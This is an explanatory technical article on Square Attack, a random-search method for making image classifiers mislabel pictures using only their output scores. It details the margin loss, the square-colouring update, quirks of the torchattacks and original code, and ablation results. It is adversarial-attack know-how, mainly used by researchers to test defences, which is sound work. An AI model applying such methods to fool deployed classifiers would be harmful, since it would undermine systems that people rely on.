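# Square Attack: how its random search is designed and what its convergence theorem proves

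## What a score-based attack sees, may change and is judged by

Square Attack tests image classifiers by searching for a small change to a picture that makes the classifier mislabel it. It repeatedly recolours a randomly placed square of the image, runs the classifier again, and keeps the new colours if they reduce the correct class's lead in score over the highest-scoring other class. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, a team of four from EPFL and the University of Tübingen, introduced the method in *Square Attack* (2019), which appeared at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2020.

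Square Attack is mainly used to check defences, which are training methods or add-ons meant to make a classifier harder to fool. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built it into AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that they recommend as the minimum test for any new defence. It is the only one of the four that does not use gradients. AutoAttack is still widely used. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the current standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference benchmark for robustness.

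### What the attacker can see

An image classifier is a function $f$ that takes an image and returns one score per class. A colour image of $w$ by $w$ pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so it consists of $d = 3w^2$ numbers, which researchers usually rescale to lie between 0 and 1. With $K$ classes, the classifier is $f:[0,1]^d \to \mathbb{R}^K$, where $f_k(x)$ is the score of class $k$ for image $x$, and it predicts the class with the highest score. Inception v3, one of the networks on which Andriushchenko and colleagues compare attacks, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so $d$ is 268,203.

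A white-box attack uses the network's weights to compute the gradient of a score with respect to the image, a list of $d$ numbers giving the rate at which the score changes as each pixel value changes. A score-based attack has no access to weights or gradients, but it can submit any image and read off the $K$ scores. Each evaluation of the classifier on one image is a query, and the attack is designed to use few queries. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) distinguishes score-based attacks from decision-based ones, which learn only the winning label. Decision-based attacks are harder and tend to need more queries, as *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) points out.

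This restricted setting matters for two reasons. The first is practical. As *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) notes, an app may return confidence scores for any picture a user uploads while its maker keeps the network private. The second is evaluating robustness with few queries, which is the primary goal for Andriushchenko and colleagues. A researcher who tests a defence often has the weights but deliberately doesn't use them, because gradients can mislead (more on this below).

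### What the attacker may change

Take an image $x$ that the classifier gets right, with correct class $y$. An adversarial example for $x$ is another image $\hat{x}$ that meets three conditions:

$$\arg\max_k f_k(\hat{x}) \neq y, \qquad \|\hat{x}-x\|_p \le \epsilon, \qquad \hat{x}\in[0,1]^d.$$

The classifier must misclassify the changed image, the change must be no larger than a budget $\epsilon$, and the result must still be a valid image. Any wrong class will do, so the problem is untargeted. The subscript $p$ specifies how to measure the size of the change, and two choices of $p$ matter here.

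The ℓ∞ size of a change to an image is the largest amount by which any single pixel value moves. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, a value of 0.40 may move anywhere between 0.35 and 0.45, but a value of 0.98 may rise only to 1, because the image must stay valid. All 268,203 values may move by the full budget at once, because the limit applies to each value separately. Apart from the validity limit, the allowed set is a cube with centre $x$ and side $2\epsilon$. At a corner of the cube, every value has moved by exactly $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$.

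The ℓ2 size is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing one value by 0.3 and another by 0.4 gives an ℓ2 size of $\sqrt{0.09+0.16}=0.5$. All pixel values share one budget. For ImageNet, the large photograph collection used in most of these experiments, the usual ℓ2 budget is 5. On Inception v3, this allows an attack to turn 25 values from fully off to fully on, or to move all 268,203 values by a little under 0.01 each. ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets are therefore not comparable as numbers. For example, a corner of the ℓ∞ cube with $\epsilon=0.05$ lies at an ℓ2 distance of about 26 from the original.

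The budget is a rough proxy for the requirement that the picture still shows the same thing. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, nearly 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, all the attacks that Andriushchenko and colleagues compare leave visible marks. They had to reduce the budget to 4/255 to get changes that people do not notice.

### The margin loss

To search, the attacker needs a number that tells whether a change has helped even when the classifier's answer stays the same. Square Attack uses the margin loss, the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others:

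$$L(\hat{x}) = s_y - \max_{k\neq y} s_k,$$

where $s_k$ is short for $f_k(\hat{x})$, the score of class $k$ for the changed image.

Suppose a classifier knows three classes and the picture shows a cat. The scores below are invented.

| Image | Cat | Fox | Dog | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| First change | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Second change | 3.1 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
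| Third change | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.2 | −0.2 |

The first change more than doubles the score for "dog" and earns nothing, because "fox" is still the closest rival. The second leaves the answer at "cat" but brings the image close to the boundary. The third gets it over: a margin below zero means that the classifier has the image wrong. An adversarial example therefore exists exactly when the smallest possible margin inside the budget is negative, and the attacker's task becomes

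$$\min_{\hat{x}\in[0,1]^d} L(\hat{x}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\hat{x}-x\|_p\le\epsilon,$$

with queries as the only source of information about $f$. Nobody needs the true minimum. Any point below zero will do, and the attack stops at the first one it finds.

Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the margin loss needed too many queries when the attacker wants one particular wrong class. They suspect that the highest-scoring class other than the target keeps switching from one step to the next, so that successive changes partly cancel. For targeted attacks they therefore use a cross-entropy loss, which depends on the scores of all classes.

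### Searching without gradients

Random search is about the simplest way to attack such a problem. Andriushchenko and colleagues credit it to a 1963 paper by the Soviet engineer L. A. Rastrigin, though Rastrigin (1960), in *Extremum control by means of random scan*, had already proposed a method of this kind for control systems with many parameters, along with a device to carry it out. The procedure is short:

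1. Start somewhere and measure the loss.
2. Draw a random change and add it to the current point.
3. Measure the loss again.
4. If it has fallen, keep the change. Otherwise go back to the point before.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss is low enough or the queries run out.

A run on the cat picture might measure margins of 1.5, 1.7, 1.2, 1.3 and 0.9. It would discard the second and fourth images and build on the third and fifth. Every proposal starts from the best image so far, unlike in a search that samples random points from the allowed set and picks the best. In the original scheme, the random change has a fixed length and a uniformly random direction. Later variants differ mainly in how they draw this change.

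The main alternative is to estimate the gradient from scores alone, by finite differences. To learn how the loss reacts to one pixel value, nudge that value up by a tiny $h$, then down by $h$, query both images, and divide the difference in loss by $2h$. This takes two queries per pixel value, so Chen and colleagues count 536,406 evaluations for a single full gradient on Inception v3. That is more than fifty times the 10,000 queries that the standard ImageNet comparison allows for the entire attack on an image. Chen and colleagues get around it by updating a few pixel values at a time. Others probe along a random direction $u$ through the whole image and use

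$$g = \frac{f(x+\mu u)-f(x)}{\mu}\,u$$

as a crude gradient, where $f$ now stands for the loss and $\mu$ for the length of the probe.

*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) writes gradient estimation and random search in the same notation, which shows that both rely on the quantity $f(x+\mu u)-f(x)$. Gradient estimation uses the size of this difference, and $\mu$ has to be small for the difference divided by $\mu$ to approximate a slope. Random search uses only the sign to accept or reject the whole step, so the step can be as large as the perturbation budget allows. Because only the sign matters, multiplying all of a classifier's scores by a positive constant changes neither its predicted labels nor the decisions of a random search on the margin.

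Methods that follow gradients are sensitive to scale, and this can cause gradient masking. A model masks its gradients when they give an attacker no useful direction even though adversarial examples lie nearby. The model then looks robust to attacks that follow gradients, often including those that estimate them by finite differences, but it remains vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

Croce and Hein give an example of gradient masking in a defended network for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The network was so confident that finite-precision arithmetic rounded the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss to exactly zero for almost every pixel value, and the standard white-box attack made no progress. Dividing the scores by a constant made the same attack far more informative. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) lists gradient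 masking among the most common reasons why a defence seems to work and later breaks.

Random search needs no gradients, but it uses each query only to decide whether to keep a proposed change. Whether it succeeds within 10,000 queries depends on which changes it proposes, and Andriushchenko and colleagues chose theirs to suit the structure of convolutional networks.

The basic part of such a network is the convolutional filter, a small grid of weights, say 3 by 3, that slides across the image. At each position the network multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products to get one entry of the layer's output. For colour images the filter has one grid per channel, and the sum runs over all three. A filter with −1 down its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 down the right detects vertical edges. It gives zero on a plain patch, and $3\times(0.8-0.2)=1.8$ where a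 dark area of value 0.2 on the left meets a bright one of value 0.8 on the right. It will matter later that each output depends only on a small block of neighbouring pixels, and that the operation is linear. Because it is linear, the change a perturbation makes to the first layer's sums is the filter applied to the perturbation alone, whatever the image.

### How the results are counted

The experiments use four measures. The failure rate is the share of correctly classified images for which the attack finds no adversarial example within the query limit. The average and median number of queries are calculated over the successful attacks. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier still gets right under attack. If a classifier gets 760 of 1,000 images right and the attack fails on 38 of them, the failure rate is 5% and the robust accuracy is 3.8%. Papers about query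 efficiency on ordinary networks tend to report the failure rate, and papers about defences report robust accuracy.

The average and median number of queries can differ greatly, because a few images need hundreds or thousands. For example, if five successful attacks take 1, 4, 11, 24 and 960 queries, the median is 11 and the average is 200.

A more serious problem is that both figures leave out the failures, so a query average means little without the failure rate. An attack that fails on every hard image keeps a low average, while the average of one that eventually solves them includes the queries they took. With an ℓ2 budget of 5 on Inception v3, Andriushchenko and colleagues report an average of 1,100 queries for Square Attack and 651 for SimBA, an earlier attack that adds small changes along mutually perpendicular directions. But SimBA fails on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on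 7.1%. On the images that both of them and a third attack, Bandits, all solve, Square Attack averages 352 queries and SimBA 647. Counting each failure as the full 10,000 queries also puts Square Attack ahead, with averages of roughly 1,730 and 3,970.

Robust accuracy is defined by the worst change within the budget, but an attack may not find that change, so the measured figure is only an upper bound on the true one. On the CIFAR-10 network with the vanishing gradients, Croce and Hein measured 79.67% with their own gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss, 47.99% with Square Attack, and 40.22% when they counted an image as lost if any of AutoAttack's four attacks broke it. Occasionally a proof also gives a lower bound. For one network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the developers certified a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack lowered the measured figure to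 93.96%, so the true value lies between the two. Most networks have no such certificate, and for them a high measured robust accuracy may only mean that the attack was weak.

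## The search loop and the update under a per-pixel limit

Andriushchenko and colleagues describe Square Attack as a search loop and a rule for drawing the next change. The loop is the same whether the budget limits the change to each pixel value (ℓ∞) or to the image as a whole. The rule depends on the budget and is simplest for ℓ∞.

### One pass through the loop

The attack begins by adding random vertical stripes to the image, which move every pixel value by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. It uses its first query to measure the margin of the striped image. If the classifier still classifies that image correctly, the attack repeats the steps below, where $x$ is the original image, $\hat{x}$ the best image so far, $w$ the width in pixels and $c$ the number of colour channels.

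1. Take the side length $h$ from a schedule that shrinks the squares as the attack goes on.
2. Draw a row offset $r$ and a column offset $s$, each uniformly from $0, 1, \dots, w-h$. The square then always fits inside the image.
3. For each colour channel, draw $+2\epsilon$ or $-2\epsilon$ with equal probability. Every pixel of the square gets that number in that channel, and the change is zero everywhere else.
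4. Add the change to $\hat{x}$. Clip every value to within $\epsilon$ of the original, and then to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Query the classifier on the result and compute the margin.
6. If the margin is lower than the lowest so far, the new image replaces $\hat{x}$. Otherwise discard it.

Steps 2 and 3 are specific to ℓ∞. Written as a formula, the update $\delta$ for channel $i$ is

$$\delta_{r+1:r+h,\; s+1:s+h,\; i} = \rho_i, \qquad \rho_i \in \{-2\epsilon, +2\epsilon\}, \qquad i=1,\dots,c.$$

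Suppose a 224 by 224 pixel picture, with $\epsilon = 0.05$ and a scheduled side length of $h=50$. If the draws are $r=107$ and $s=158$, the square covers rows 108 to 157 and columns 159 to 208, about 5% of the picture. Three coin flips might then give $+0.1$ for red, $-0.1$ for green and $-0.1$ for blue.

Andriushchenko and colleagues report that a single update rarely reduces the loss by much. The loop stops at the first misclassified image, so the adversarial examples it returns probably tend to lie just across the decision boundary.

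### Why adding 2ε repaints the square

The largest allowed change is $\epsilon$, so it may seem odd to add twice that and cut off the excess. The reason is that the pixel already carries a change from an earlier step. Take a pixel value that was 0.40 in the original image, with $\epsilon=0.05$, so that it may lie between 0.35 and 0.45:

| Current value | Added | Sum | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
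| 0.35 | +0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.45 | +0.10 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.35 | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.45 | −0.10 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

After clipping, the new value depends only on the sign of the step. The current value is never below $x_i-\epsilon$, so adding $2\epsilon$ brings it to at least $x_i+\epsilon$, and clipping brings it back to exactly $x_i+\epsilon$. Adding only $\epsilon$ would return a value at 0.35 to its original 0.40 but leave a neighbour already at the top of its range unchanged, so the perturbation within the square would depend on earlier updates. The code published by Andriushchenko and colleagues sets the perturbation in the square directly to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, which gives the same image.

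Each step therefore tints a square with one of eight colours, since each of the three channels can go up or down. Raising all three makes the square lighter, and raising red while lowering green and blue makes it redder. The details of the photograph remain visible under the tint. This is a one-colour update, meaning that within each channel the sign is the same across the whole square. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose it because it worked better in their experiments than giving each pixel its own random sign.

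Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021), in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, describe each proposal as a square with a size, a position drawn uniformly from all that fit, and a colour drawn uniformly from the $2^c$ possible ones, where $c$ is the number of channels. A greyscale image has one channel, so its two colours are lighter and darker. With 50-pixel squares on a 224-pixel colour image, there are $175 \times 175 \times 8 = 245{,}000$ possible proposals at a given step, compared with $2^{150{,}528}$ ways to give each pixel value a plus or a minus. The uniform draws also do not use anything the search has learned about the image. Yatsura and colleagues consider them a simple baseline that may not be the best choice. They trained small networks to choose the size and colour during the attack, but left the position uniform.

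Each new square replaces the perturbation beneath it, including any part of an earlier square. The grids below show the signs of the perturbation on a 4 by 4 pixel greyscale image, with squares of side 2.

```
Start         Lighter square     Darker square
              in the middle      at bottom right

+ − − +       + − − +            + − − +
+ − − +       + + + +            + + + +
+ − − +       + + + +            + + − −
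+ − − +       + − − +            + − − −
```

Suppose both squares lower the margin, so the attack keeps both. The darker square reverses one of the lighter square's four pixels, leaving an L shape. Overlapping squares can thus produce shapes that aren't square. The darker square also covers one pixel that was already dark, so it changes only three of its four pixels.

If all four pixels had already been dark, the proposal would have been identical to the current image, so the query would have returned the same scores. On a colour image, this happens with probability 1/8 when a square falls on an area of a single colour. At the start, a large square rarely falls on such an area because the stripes are one pixel wide. But a single-pixel square always covers just one colour, so one in eight of its proposals is wasted.

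The published code of Andriushchenko and colleagues compares the repainted square with the current one before querying the classifier, and draws another colour if no value differs. The check only catches complete duplicates, so a square that changes a single pixel still goes to the classifier.

### Why the perturbation stays at the corners

The search moves from corner to corner of the ℓ∞ cube, because the initial stripes put every value at one end of its allowed range and each repainted square keeps its values at one end or the other. This design is based on an observation by Andriushchenko and colleagues, in agreement with earlier work, that successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually have the value $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ in all their components. According to Yatsura and colleagues, several attacks rely on this finding, which reduces a continuous problem to a discrete one.

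There is a simple reason to expect it. If the margin were a linear function of the pixel values with slopes $g_i$, a perturbation $\delta$ would change it by

$$\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

Each term of a linear function depends on one value only, and it is lowest when $\delta_i$ is as far from zero as the budget allows, in the direction opposite to the slope. The best perturbation of a linear function is therefore always at a corner. A neural network is at most roughly linear over a small region, and its lowest margin may lie inside the cube. For example, a classifier might read a single value, originally 0.40, and err only between 0.41 and 0.43. With a budget of 0.05, an adversarial example exists, but the two corners are 0.35 and 0.45, and the classifier gets both right. A search over corners would fail here no matter how many queries it had. For image networks, searching only corners is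 a bet that such cases are rare enough to justify the smaller search space.

Because it stays at the corners, the attack also has no step size to tune. However, its changes are more visible. The search can move a pixel value from one end of its range to the other, but it cannot restore the original value unless that value is already the minimum or maximum an image allows. The final image carries the full perturbation everywhere else, even if a small patch would have fooled the classifier.

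The limits of the image itself break the pattern in places. After clipping to the range from 0 to 1, the two possible values are

$$\hat{x}_i \in \{\max(0,\,x_i-\epsilon),\ \min(1,\,x_i+\epsilon)\}.$$

Each value has two possible settings, and both are a full $\epsilon$ from the original only if the original lies between $\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$. Otherwise, the limits on valid pixel values shorten the cube, and the search visits the corners of the resulting box. Repainting works as before because the sign of the step still decides between the two settings.

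Clipping to the valid pixel range matters little for a photograph in mid-tones but a great deal for MNIST, where most of each image is a black background with value 0. With a budget of 0.3, a lighter square raises the background to 0.3 and a darker square sets it back to 0, so the search can restore the original background pixels.

### Squares that can go anywhere and be painted over

Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that earlier attacks using square patches confine the squares to a fixed grid, while theirs searches over position as well as colour. On a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, a grid allows 64 positions for a $4 \times 4$-pixel square, while free placement allows $29 \times 29 = 841$.

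Free placement can help when the area to which the network is sensitive does not line up with the grid. Suppose that area is a 4-by-4 block whose corner lies in the middle of a 4-by-4 tile. The block overlaps four tiles, so a grid method has to recolour 64 pixels to cover 16. A free square can cover the block exactly, though the attack has to find the right position by chance. Andriushchenko and colleagues say free placement makes the attack more flexible and effective, which is plausible. But the grid-based attacks they compare it with differ from Square Attack in other ways, including how they choose the next change, so their lower success rates don't show how much placement alone contributes.

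Free placement also covers pixels unevenly. Of the 841 possible positions, 16 cover any given pixel near the middle of the image, but only one covers a given corner pixel. Because the search chooses among these positions uniformly, it tries fewer changes at the edges.

SimBA, the earlier attack that takes small steps in mutually perpendicular directions, is also a random search of a kind, and it too keeps a step only if it helps. Its weakness, according to Andriushchenko and colleagues, is that it cannot undo a step later, because each new direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. For the same reason, $k$ accepted steps of length $\alpha$ give the perturbation an ℓ2 size of $\alpha\sqrt{k}$. If each step has length 0.2, an ℓ2 budget of 5 runs out after 625 accepted steps, including any that helped early on but now do harm. In Square Attack, a new square replaces the old colours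 and takes up no additional budget.

However, a new square can replace an earlier one only if doing so immediately lowers the margin. If two old squares are both bad choices but correcting either one alone would raise the margin, the search keeps both unless a single new square happens to correct them together.

The search accepts or rejects each proposal as a whole. Wang (2022), in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, tested whether painting several squares per query makes the attack more efficient, using 1,000 ImageNet images, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. The table gives the average number of queries for three networks and the failure rate on Inception v3.

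| Squares per query | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Failure rate, Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 218 | 78 | 32 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 225 | 84 | 32 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 253 | 102 | 36 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 345 | 139 | 53 | 0.6% |
| 16 | 431 | 194 | 78 | 0.9% |

One square works at least as well as any other number on every network, except for a difference in failure rate of one image in a thousand between one and two squares. This is probably because the attack measures only the combined effect of the squares on the classifier's output. If one square lowers the margin by 0.03 and another raises it by 0.05, the attack rejects both, although it would have kept the first on its own. If the numbers are reversed, it keeps the harmful square along with the useful one. Sixteen squares of the usual size also cover up to sixteen times the area of one, and Wang's comparison does not separate the effect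 of area from that of number.

### Where the code departs from the algorithm

Many researchers run Square Attack from a library instead of the original code. The PyTorch library torchattacks contains a widely used version, whose documentation refers to the AutoAttack repository. This version follows the loop above, with explicit steps for adding $\pm2\epsilon$ and clipping, but some details differ.

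The algorithm draws each offset of the square's position from 0 to $w-h$ inclusive. The torchattacks code multiplies a random number below 1 by $w-h$ and rounds down, so its largest offset is $w-h-1$. With a 4-pixel square on a 32-pixel image, the largest offset is 27 instead of 28, and the square never reaches the last row or column. At the default settings no square is as wide as the image, so those pixels keep their starting stripes throughout the attack.

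Andriushchenko and colleagues' original code has the same gap, because it draws the offsets with a NumPy function that excludes its upper limit and sets that limit to $w-h$. The untouched strip makes up 63 of the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, about 6%, but only 0.7% of an image for Inception v3. It carries a full-budget perturbation that the search cannot improve. The effect on the results is probably small, but any effect should make classifiers look slightly more robust than they would under the algorithm as described.

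The original code accepts a proposal only if it strictly lowers the loss, while torchattacks also accepts any misclassified proposal, whatever its loss. With the margin loss this makes no difference, because the search continues only while the best margin is above zero, and any misclassified image has a lower margin.

The difference between the original rule and the torchattacks rule can matter with the cross-entropy loss, which Andriushchenko and colleagues use when the attacker wants a particular wrong class. Suppose the target is "dog" and the classifier currently gives cat 50%, dog 45% and fox 5%. A new square changes this to cat 35%, dog 40% and fox 25%. The classifier now predicts "dog", so the attack has succeeded, but the loss has risen from 0.80 to 0.92 because the probability of "dog" has fallen. Under the original rule, the search discards this image and continues, while under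 the torchattacks rule it keeps the image and stops.

torchattacks lacks the check for squares that change nothing. On CIFAR-10, its default settings allow 5,000 steps, and for roughly the last 1,000 of them the square is a single pixel. An image that survives that long loses about 125 queries to repainting pixels in the colour they already have.

torchattacks draws one square and one colour per step and applies them to all images in a batch, while the original code draws a separate square for each image. Any single image gets the same distribution of proposals either way. But in torchattacks a lucky or unlucky sequence of squares affects the whole batch, so the average over a test set can vary more between random seeds.

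## Squares, rectangles, scattered pixels and single pixels compared by experiment

The one-colour update combines two choices, a square shape and a shared sign within each channel. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these choices by changing one or both, keeping the rest of the attack the same, and counting the queries it needed.

The target was a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer convolutional network, trained normally on ImageNet. The experiment used 1,000 images, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. Every run in the table below started from random vertical stripes and followed the same shrinking schedule. The first squares are 50 pixels wide and cover 2,500 of the image's 50,176 pixels, or 7,500 pixel values. In the scattered variants, the attack changes as many pixels as the square would contain but picks them at random from the whole image.

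| Pixels changed | Signs drawn | Signs in a first update | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | One per pixel and channel | 7,500 | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | One per channel | 3 | 339 | 53 |
| Square | One per pixel and channel | 7,500 | 153 | 15 |
| Square | One for all values | 1 | 129 | 18 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | 3 | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per channel | 3 | 73 | 11 |

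The last row is the attack as published. All six variants had a failure rate of 0.0% on 1,000 images, so none failed and the averages cover the same images.

### What the square and the shared sign each contribute

Grouping the pixels into a square reduces the average number of queries more than using one sign per channel does. Grouping cuts the average from 401 to 153 with independent signs, a factor of 2.6, and from 339 to 73 with one sign per channel, a factor of 4.6. Using one sign per channel cuts it by a factor of 1.2 for scattered pixels (401 to 339) and 2.1 for squares (153 to 73).

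The square and the shared sign each reduce the average number of queries by a larger factor when the other is in place. If their effects were independent, the factors of 2.6 for the square and 1.2 for the shared sign would multiply and bring the average down from 401 to about 130, but the measured average is 73.

The positions of the scattered pixels may explain this. When an update changes 5% of the pixels at random, a changed pixel has on average only 0.4 changed pixels among its eight neighbours, so giving them all the same sign creates hardly any patches of uniform colour. In a square 50 pixels wide, 92% of the pixels have all eight neighbours changed, so a shared sign makes the whole area one uniform patch, while independent signs make it noise. This fits the idea that convolutional networks react strongly to uniform patches, but the experiment measured only the number of queries, not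 the network's internal responses.

The hard images account for most of each average. With scattered pixels and independent signs, half of the images need 48 queries or fewer, so the other half must average at least 750. With one-colour squares, the published update, half need 11 or fewer and the other half average at most 145. The squares therefore save a few dozen queries per image on the easy half and more than 600 on the hard half.

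Even the weakest variant, the scattered update with independent signs, does better than some earlier attacks. It averaged 401 queries and never failed, while Bandits, which estimates gradients from scores, averaged 727 queries on the same network and failed on 1.4% of the images. So part of Square Attack's advantage over Bandits must come from features all six variants share, such as the full-budget changes and the striped start.

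Andriushchenko and colleagues apply their convergence theorem to the square with independent signs. They say this update already beats earlier attacks in success rate and median queries, which is correct on this network. It has a failure rate of 0.0% and a median of 15 queries, compared with 0.1% and 39 for SignHunter, the strongest earlier attack by average queries. But it averages 153 queries, while SignHunter averages 129. The complete attack beats SignHunter on all three measures, so its lead in average queries depends on the shared sign.

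### One sign for each channel, or one for all three

The best of the three options draws one random sign per color channel and applies it across the whole square, which takes 73 queries on average. Using a single sign for all channels raises the average to 129, nearly as bad as drawing a separate sign for every pixel and channel, because the square can then become lighter or darker but not redder or bluer.

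Yatsura and colleagues trained a colour chooser that takes account of which colours have recently lowered the margin, and its choices seem at first to support the opposite conclusion. When it attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, it chose black and white, the two colours with the same sign in every channel, about 18% of the time each, compared with 12.5% for a uniform draw over the eight colours.

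So lighter and darker squares may be the most useful colours individually, at least on that classifier. But the learned chooser still picked one of the other six colours almost two-thirds of the time, and its preferences helped little. On another robust CIFAR-10 classifier, with the original schedule for the size of the squares, it lowered the measured robust accuracy from 67.5% with uniform colours to 67.2% at 5,000 queries, and from 70.8% to 69.9% at 2,500. At 500 queries it did slightly worse than uniform colours. Having all eight colours available seems to matter much more than drawing them in the right proportions, although the two experiments used different networks and different data.

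### Which gaps are larger than chance

Square Attack's results vary slightly between runs because its search is random. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the complete attack on the ResNet-50 with 10 random seeds. Across seeds, the average number of queries was 72 with a standard deviation of 2, the median was 11 with a standard deviation of 1, and the failure rate stayed at 0.0%.

The paper reports no repeated runs for the other variants. If their standard deviations are also about 3% of the average, they would be around 3 queries for rectangles, 4 for squares with independent signs and 11 for scattered pixels with independent signs. On that assumption, all the gaps between averages discussed above are too large to be chance. The smallest, between rectangles and squares, is 20 queries, about six times the expected standard deviation of the difference between two runs.

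The medians separate the variants less clearly. The published update's median of 11 has a standard deviation of 1, or about 9%. If the other medians vary by a similar proportion, the two scattered variants (48 and 53) are not reliably different, and neither are independent-sign squares and rectangles (15 and 16). The published update's median is lower than all of these by a margin that chance probably does not explain.

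The repeated runs measure only how much the attack's own randomness affects the results. They don't show whether the results hold for other images, other networks or smaller perturbation budgets, and this network is easy to attack at a budget of 0.05. The attack succeeds on half of the images within 11 queries, when the squares are still 35 to 50 pixels wide. The medians therefore mostly compare large updates, and only the averages contain much information about small ones.

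Harder targets also give noisier results. On a robust MNIST network, the attack averaged 299 queries over 10 seeds, with a standard deviation of 47 (16%). Rectangles need 27% more queries than squares, and a single run on that network could easily hide a gap of that size.

### How fair the comparison with rectangles is

The rectangle variant differs from the square in more than its proportions. At each step Andriushchenko and colleagues draw two random numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from an exponential distribution with mean 1 and use a rectangle with sides $\alpha s$ and $\beta s$, where $s$ is the side of the square that the schedule prescribes. The two draws are independent, so the expected area is

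$$\mathbb{E}[\alpha s\cdot\beta s] = s^2\,\mathbb{E}[\alpha]\,\mathbb{E}[\beta] = s^2 .$$

The rectangle's area matches the square's only on average. Draws of 2.1 and 0.3 with $s=50$ give a strip of 105 by 15 pixels, which has 1,575 pixels compared with 2,500 for the square. Ignoring rounding and image edges, the distribution implies that half of the rectangles are at least three times as long as they are wide. Half have less than about 0.4 times the area of the square, nearly a quarter have less than a tenth of it, and one in twenty has more than four times as much.

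The 93 queries for rectangles thus reflect both longer shapes and a widely varying area. The varying area could be responsible for part of the loss, because the attack also slows down when its squares are much too large or too small. It could also have helped, if the attack occasionally tried a size that suited the image better than the scheduled one, and then the long shape alone would add more than the 20 queries in the table. Rectangles with a fixed ratio and exactly the scheduled area, such as 25 by 100 pixels in place of 50 by 50, would separate the two effects, but Andriushchenko and colleagues did not test these.

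In the experiment, an exactly square shape mattered much less than keeping the pixels connected. Replacing squares with irregular rectangles added 20 queries on average, while scattering the pixels added 266.

The comparison may also be unfair to the scattered variants, because all runs used an initial fraction of 0.05, the value that worked best for the complete attack. Scattered pixels might work better with a different number of pixels per step, and the gaps of 2.6 and 4.6 times could shrink if each variant were run at its own best setting.

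### An independent test of compact shapes

*Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) later compared update shapes using a different search. It divided each image into areas and flipped the perturbation in one area at a time, from $+\epsilon$ to $-\epsilon$ or back, keeping a flip unless the result was worse. The search was the same for every way of dividing the image, so differences in success come from the areas alone. The test attacked a ResNet-18 trained to resist attacks, using 5,000 ImageNet images, a budget of 4/255 and 500 queries per image.

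To produce the areas they used a standard algorithm that groups pixels by colour and position. A weight decides how much position counts compared with colour. When the weight is very large, the areas become equal squares on a grid. When it is small, they follow the colours of the photograph and can be ragged. Oe and colleagues described each division with two numbers. One is the spread of colours within the areas. The other is compactness, which for an area $|s|$ with perimeter $|R|$ is

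$$Q = \frac{4\pi |s|}{|R|^2}.$$

Compactness is 1 for a circle, about 0.79 for a square, and about 0.59 for a rectangle three times as long as it is wide. The attack succeeded more often when the areas were compact and had little colour variation inside them.

The result agrees with the ablation on compactness, even though it comes from a different network, a smaller budget and a different search method. It also suggests that squares are not the best possible shape, because they do not follow the edges in the picture. But it is a weak test of shape alone, because one weight controls both compactness and colour variation, and the experiment covers only one network and one random seed.

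Oe and colleagues then built a full attack that uses areas fitted to the image, called superpixels. With 1,000 queries, it did better than Square Attack on all 19 networks they tested. On the ResNet-18 above, the share of images misclassified after the attack was 61.98%, compared with 58.72% for Square Attack. On a normally trained ResNet-50, the shares were 87.28% and 84.64%. These shares include images that the network already misclassified before the attack.

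They ran each attack with one seed, and single runs on robust ImageNet networks can be unreliable. Yatsura and colleagues ran Square Attack three times on the same kind of ResNet-18 and one other robust network, using 1,000 images, and found standard errors in robust accuracy between 0.6 and 1.4 percentage points. A three-point gap on one network would be only moderately convincing, but a gap in the same direction on all 19 is unlikely to be due to chance.

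More seriously, the two attacks differ in much more than shape. The superpixel attack starts by raising every pixel value by $\epsilon$, whereas Square Attack starts with stripes. The superpixel attack also flips one colour channel at a time and goes through all areas of one size before moving on to smaller ones. Any of these differences could explain the improvement. On the normally trained ResNet-50, the advantage also disappears at a limit of 100 queries, with shares of 47.52% for superpixels and 47.56% for Square Attack.

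Yatsura and colleagues mention learning to use shapes other than squares as future work. A direct test would be to replace Square Attack's squares with areas fitted to the image and change nothing else.

### Single pixels

The scattered variants change many pixels at every step, unlike a search that changes one pixel at a time. With the ablation's settings, the schedule halves the changed share of the image eight times, which shrinks the square from 50 pixels wide to 3. Each update therefore still changes about 9 pixels in the last 2,000 queries.

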